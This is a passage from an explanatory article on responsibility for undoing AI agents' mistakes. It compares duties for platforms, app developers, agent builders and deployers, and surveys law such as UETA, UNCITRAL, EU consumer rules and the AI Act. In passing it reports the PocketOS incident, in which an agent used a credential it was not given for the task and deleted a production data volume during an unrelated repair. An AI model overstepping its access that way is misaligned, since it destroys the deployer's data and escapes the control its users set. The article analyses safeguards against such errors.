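Only the developer of a service can supply a proper way to undo most of its actions. A host can restore a car-booking system's data, but the system's developer has to build the function that releases the car, refunds the deposit and tells the driver. The developer also knows each function's side effects, which people building a platform or harness can often only guess.

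Railway is a developer in this sense too, since agents call its functions directly, and it had already built much of what an agent needs. Changes made in its dashboard wait in a list until someone reviews them. Its MCP server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects an agent may reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that agents should use these routes instead of the raw API. The PocketOS agent used the raw API because it also worked, and the safer routes give little protection while that API remains open to agents.

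There are many developers, and most are small firms, more like PocketOS than Railway. A firm with a handful of employees won't build selective undo for every function, but it can get simpler safeguards from platforms and software libraries that include them by default. Some developers don't want agents in their products and have little reason to pay for making agents safe there.

### The case for agent builders

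The agent builder introduced the error. Railway and PocketOS had both been running without this accident until an agent deleted a volume as a step in an unrelated repair. Of the three parties, only the builder sees the user's request, and it can change the harness for all its users in a single update. If an agent works with a thousand services, one correction by its builder applies across all of them, which is as broad as any fix a platform can offer.

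This argument is strongest for rules that don't depend on how the service works. One such rule is that an agent may use only the credentials someone has given it for the task. A harness that enforced this rule, by hiding credential files or stripping their contents from what the agent reads, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion without any code specific to Railway volumes. The same rule would help prevent accidents on services that have no undo.

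Crane, however, had bought what the vendors recommended, a leading model in a leading tool with written safety rules. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything before approval. Crane infers that the services have to enforce the rules. That is right for undoing mistakes, because a builder can't add an undo function to someone else's API. For preventing them, the better inference is that builders should enforce their rules in the harness's ordinary code instead of relying on the model to follow written instructions, although these safeguards cover only the builder's own agents.

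### The case for users and deploying companies

Whoever deploys an agent decides what it can reach and how much protection the data deserves. PocketOS itself left a powerful token where an agent could read it and went three months without an independent backup. Deployers can also add safeguards suited to their own work. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent might overwrite good job records with new ones. A consultant added a second agent that first puts new records in a temporary store, and an employee is told about suspected duplicates in time to undo the change. Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends fixed scripts for critical changes, and these scripts can also write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation.

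Companies can also buy rollback tools. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released one that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings and can reverse an agent's changes to them.

These duties are fair only if users can find out what they are choosing. Crane says nothing in the token flow warned of the token's power, and Railway largely agrees. Users also often have poor options for controlling an agent. Salerno and colleagues cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model. They also note that people in Yan's experiment had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. It is reasonable to expect a company to keep a backup and separate its credentials, which it can do once, in advance, but not to expect an employee to catch the one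 bad command in an afternoon of good ones.

Whoever stores the data or provides the service is mainly responsible for making actions reversible, since nobody else can do it. The agent builder is responsible for keeping the agent within its task, and the deploying company is responsible for managing access and keeping an independent copy of the data. If only one of these can be done, it should be making actions reversible at the service, because reversal still works when the agent, its builder and the user have all made mistakes.

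### Shared infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose that some of this work shouldn't belong to any single product. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with other people, companies and institutions. They compare it to HTTPS, the protocol that lets any browser make a secure connection to any website. They give it three functions: attributing actions to particular agents and their users, shaping agents' interactions, and detecting and remedying harmful actions. The third includes rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions.

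A harness currently has to handle each service's reversal process separately, because one service calls it "restore", another allows it only within 48 hours and a third requires an email. With a shared rollback protocol, a service could return a reversal code and a deadline with every change, and the user could later use the code to undo the change without the agent's help. Banks already do something similar when they reverse fraudulent card payments under rules that many banks share.

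The weak point of a rollback protocol is adoption, because services and agent builders each gain little from supporting it until the other does. It also can't reverse actions that have no inverse, such as leaking a document. Rollbacks can also shift the loss to someone who wasn't at fault. If a shop has already posted an order, for example, somebody has to pay for the return.

Attribution would not have been enough at PocketOS either. Railway could have delayed agents' requests for longer if it could have identified them, but this request carried an ordinary customer's token and looked like one from a deployment script. A safeguard that applies to every caller is more reliable than one that depends on agents identifying themselves, and some agents currently have good reason not to identify themselves.

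### Must a site admit agents?

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser Comet includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it on 4 August.

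The appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law, because the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" the store. The user's browser connected to Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. EFF, a digital rights organisation that filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as technically correct. But the court limited its ruling to these facts and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. It also didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the reasoning leaves users, since Amazon might now be able to pursue them instead.

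The court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Around the same time, it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. By 25 November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block, according to Herrera's *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (2026). No court has yet decided whether sites in general must admit agents.

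Amazon has reasonable grounds for refusing. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. It also argues that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Meta responds that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Still, a shop that has to handle wrong orders and returns has good reason to want to know who placed the orders.

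The objection is that a powerful site can use safety as a reason to keep out competitors. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). That is an opponent's claim in a lawsuit, but some of Amazon's own objections are commercial. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Herrera also names advertising and search as key issues in the talks with Meta.

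This is also the main worry about placing safety duties on platforms. If a shop or the maker of an operating system had to pay for every error an outside agent made, it could exclude outside agents as too risky and offer only its own. Large companies could also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Both effects are weaker if the duty applies to an action regardless of who or what performs it. A rule that deletions stay reversible for 48 hours gives a host no reason to prefer one agent to another, and Railway's quick change suggests that it needn't be expensive. A platform that sets conditions for agents should publish them and apply them to its own agents.

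Blocking agents can also reduce safety. If a site shuts out agents that identify themselves, a builder will be tempted to make its agent look like an ordinary browser, as Amazon says Muse does. The site then can't tell which orders an agent placed, so it can't give those orders a longer cancellation period or send the owner a separate notice. Both sides would be better off if the site gave access to agents that identify themselves but could still refuse particular actions, such as changing a password.

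### Duties by party

The last column is for the common situation in which a party can't count on any of the others.

| Party | Main duties | What it can do when the others have done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Keep deleted data for a stated period, whichever route the request took; tell the owner through a channel the agent can't use; make narrow, short-lived credentials the default; report what it can restore | Delay every destructive request, keep snapshots where customers' credentials can't delete them, and confine agents to the folders and connections they need |
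| App developer | Label how reversible each function is; provide undo or compensation; apply the same limits to buttons and tool calls; accept idempotency keys | Keep a trash folder and earlier versions, and withhold permanent deletion from accounts that agents use |
| Agent builder | Compare actions with the request; use only credentials granted for the task; enforce limits outside the model; keep a log of outside effects | Treat unknown actions as irreversible, work on a copy, save the old state before each change, and ask the person when none of this is possible |
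| User or deploying company | Decide what the agent may reach; keep production credentials out of its sight; hold an independent backup and test it; name someone to respond to errors | Give the agent its own restricted account, store backups with a provider it can't log in to, and leave irreversible steps to a person or a tested script |

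## What law and standards require when an agent makes a mistake

Most of the legal rules relevant to an agent's error predate computer-use agents and assume that a person is at the keyboard. The outcome therefore often depends on whether a court treats the agent's error as the user's own.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one coffee grinder for €40. The agent enters "10" as the quantity, and the shop charges €400 without first showing an order review page.

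### Standards for the order page

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, already cover pages like this one. Criterion 3.3.4 applies where users make legal commitments or payments, change or delete stored data that they control, or submit answers to a test. As NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* sets out, such a page must meet at least one of three conditions:

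- **Reversible:** the user can reverse the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks the data for input errors and lets the user correct them.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

DAISY's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* lists the criterion at Level AA, the middle of three levels, and says it applies in WCAG 2.0 and all later versions. WCAG isn't a law, so it binds a site's owner only where legislation or a contract adopts it. It is meant to protect people with disabilities, but compliance depends on how the page works, not on whether a person or an agent fills in the form.

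A shop can meet the criterion without helping the agent's user much. Ten is a valid quantity, so a check for input errors probably wouldn't flag it. An agent can also click through a confirmation page as easily as through the order page. Only reversibility helps when the agent has missed its error. The criterion covers only web pages, so it wouldn't have applied to the API request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

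ISO 9241-110, an international standard on how people interact with computer systems, includes the principle that a system should help users avoid errors, tolerate those it can identify and help users recover. The 2006 edition called this "error tolerance", and the 2020 edition calls it "use error robustness". The principle covers desktop software as well as websites, but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and it has no pass mark. By "user" it means a person, so a team that wants its product to tolerate agents' errors has to extend the principle to agents on its own.

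### Whether the order binds the user

In the United States, the main rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to records without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The shop's checkout is an electronic agent, and the user's shopping agent very probably is too. The user therefore can't avoid being bound by the order merely by showing that no person saw it.

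The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting reaches the same result more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation, so it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent the action from being attributed to that person.

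The guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors for identifying that person, including who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. The agent builder controls many of the settings, but the user started the agent and receives the grinders, so the order is almost certainly the user's. The model law leaves open any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the agent.

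### Cancelling because of the error

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of some mistaken orders. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* covers an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", but only if the other party's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it, as with the grinder shop's.

The individual also has to meet three conditions, as PocketLaw's *Rules Applicable When Change or Error in Electronic Record Occurs* shows for Georgia:

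1. On learning of the error, promptly tell the other party about it, and that they did not intend to be bound.
2. Take reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the other party asks for that.
3. Not have used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

The user should therefore leave all ten boxes unopened, including the one they wanted, until the shop agrees on what happens to the order. The shop can't remove this protection through its terms. Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of Change or Error*, for example, doesn't let the parties vary it by agreement.

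It is uncertain whether section 10 covers an error by the user's own agent. The argument for coverage is that the agent is a tool, and a wrong number entered through a tool is still the user's error. The Ninth Circuit similarly treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's store in the Perplexity case, though under an anti-hacking law. The argument against coverage is that the section refers to an error made by "the individual", and section 14 deals separately with two programs that contract with each other. Excluding the agent's errors seems closer to the wording, but covering them fits the section's purpose better, since the missing review step harms the user in the same way whoever enters the number.

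If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, which is usually harder for the buyer. When only one side made a mistake, that side generally has to show that the other knew or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how hard it is to prove that the other side knew of a mistake when that side used a program. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract. It looked to the programmer's knowledge, and he hadn't known that the buyers were making a mistake. By the same reasoning, if an agent orders ten grinders instead of one, a checkout that accepts any quantity doesn't give the seller knowledge of the mistake.

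Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which countries can leave out, sets a similar test. The shop couldn't rely on the order if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Ten grinders could be for a café, so the shop could probably hold the user to the order, but ten washing machines for one flat would give it more reason to check with the user. The user may also struggle to meet the first condition, because people increasingly know that agents make such errors. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of its output.

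In the EU, Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires online sellers to let customers find and correct input errors before ordering. Article 10 also requires sellers to explain how to do this before the order is placed. A shop that doesn't let customers correct errors breaks the Article 11 rule regardless of who made the error. Businesses can agree with each other to waive both rules, and neither applies to contracts made entirely by email.

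The duty applies whether a person or an agent fills in the form, but a review page would satisfy it even if the agent clicked past the page without checking the order. The directive also leaves national law to decide what happens to the order when the seller provides no such page. The British rules based on the directive, for example, let the customer cancel the contract unless a court orders otherwise.

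### Cancelling without giving a reason

Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy. Internet and Technology Law's *New EU Rule Requires Easy “Cancel Contract” Button for Online Sales* explains that EU law gives them a 14-day cooling-off period for most online purchases. They can cancel without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the user, the agent or nobody made an error. For goods, the period starts on delivery, when a mistaken order is hard to miss. For services, it normally starts on the day of the contract, so an unwanted subscription can more easily go unnoticed until the period has ended.

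Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, according to Mondaq. The rule extends to traders outside the EU who direct their business at EU consumers. It leaves out contracts without a right of withdrawal, such as those for made-to-order or perishable goods and certain hotel bookings. Directive 2023/2673, published by the Council of the EU, prescribes how the function works:

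1. The trader displays it prominently throughout the withdrawal period, with the label "withdraw from contract here" or an equally clear one.
2. The consumer gives or confirms their name, the contract and an electronic address for the reply.
3. The consumer submits the statement with a separate control labelled "confirm withdrawal" or similar.
4. The trader promptly sends an acknowledgement that records the content, date and time.

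This makes an ordinary consumer purchase compensable (class R2), usually for the price of return postage. The plain text labels also suit agents. But an agent could use the function to cancel an order the user wanted, and the article includes no step for reversing a withdrawal. A harness should therefore require the user's approval before a withdrawal.

The user's position depends heavily on who they are and where they live:

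| Who ordered the ten grinders | Best way out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer in the EU | Withdraw within 14 days of delivery | May have to pay return postage |
| Consumer in a US state with UETA | Section 10, or the shop's own returns policy | A court may hold that the individual made no error |
| Company in the EU | National remedies for the missing correction step | The contract may waive the duty, and there is no consumer right of withdrawal |
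| Company in a country that has enacted Article 8 | Show that the shop should have recognised the order as unexpected | Companies often order ten of something |

Companies can agree in advance how to handle an agent's mistakes. UNCITRAL gives the example of trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions. The European Law Institute is also preparing standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is still a working draft that the institute hasn't adopted.

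### When an agent destroys data

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers a different kind of loss, harm from defective products. It makes manufacturers liable without the injured person having to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The text published by the Council of the EU counts software as a product, including cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product can be liable for it.

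Compensation is available only to natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The table shows how these limits apply to some losses an agent could cause, assuming the agent was defective.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos with no backup | Yes | Private data, including the cost of restoring them |
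| The same photos, restored free from a version history | Generally not | No material loss |
| A professor's lecture notes | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| A spreadsheet for both household and freelance accounts | No | Even partly professional use rules out a claim |
| PocketOS's database | No | The claimant is a company, and the data are professional |
| A leaked private document | No | Other laws deal with data leaks |
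| €360 for nine unwanted grinders | No | Purely financial loss |

Most of the accidents described so far therefore fall outside the directive. Even in an EU country and without Dropbox, Baude couldn't have claimed compensation for the lost notes.

Where the directive does apply, an agent's error doesn't prove that the agent was defective. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and a court judges defectiveness by the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several provisions help the claimant:

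- **Unexpected behaviour:** a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.
- **Warnings:** a notice that the agent may make mistakes doesn't make a defective agent safe.
- **Inattention:** foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A builder whose harness produces hundreds of prompts may find it hard to blame the user for approving one too many.
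- **Evidence:** if a court orders the builder to disclose relevant evidence and it doesn't, the court presumes a defect, though the builder can rebut this. A harness log that explains what happened could therefore protect the builder as well as the user.

The builder also can't reduce its liability even if a third party, such as a hosting service without undo, contributed to the damage, but it can if the user was at fault. A court might conceivably count a missing backup as the user's fault, although the directive doesn't mention this. The builder also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may exclude that defence for some products.

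App developers are manufacturers too, and courts judging a product have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. As agents become common, a notes app that lets an agent delete everything in a single call may be harder to defend. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so lacking an undo function that a competitor offers doesn't by itself make an app defective.

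Software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and cap what they will pay when something goes wrong. Article 15 of the directive prevents an agent builder from using such terms against an injured person for damage the directive covers. For other losses, including the extra grinders and PocketOS's database, the terms can still leave much of the risk with the customer, as far as national law allows.

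### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring error-tolerant design for AI systems. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: notice unexpected performance, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and decide to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

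Stopping an agent doesn't always meet the last requirement, which is to halt in a safe state. If an agent stops after giving up Tuesday's meeting room but before securing Wednesday's, it has halted, but the task isn't in a safe state. The provision on reversing an output is weaker than undo. A person can overrule an agent's decision to reject a job applicant, for example, but Article 14 doesn't require the provider to make a sent email recallable.

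These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category (European Commission, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*), so the duties cover an agent only if it counts as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably will, but one that buys coffee grinders or renumbers pages normally won't. The Commission's draft guidelines on the classification, published on 19 May 2026, aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

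*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic compliance task is to list everything the agent does externally, along with its data flows, connected systems and the people affected. A developer who has made an inventory to assign reversibility classes has done part of this work. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

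### Guidance for businesses, and what courts have left open

Official guidance is clearer about a business's agent than about a shopper's. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that businesses are responsible for an agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA advises businesses to test their agents, correct problems quickly and have people regularly check the agents' decisions. *Free agent?*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, lists user confirmation for high-risk actions among the safeguards that the CMA has identified.

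Under this guidance, the shop would be responsible if its own sales assistant had put ten grinders in the basket and told the user there was one. The guidance doesn't cover a customer's agent that enters the wrong number.

Liability for harm that agents cause to consumers was still "wide open" in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case two months later did not settle the question.
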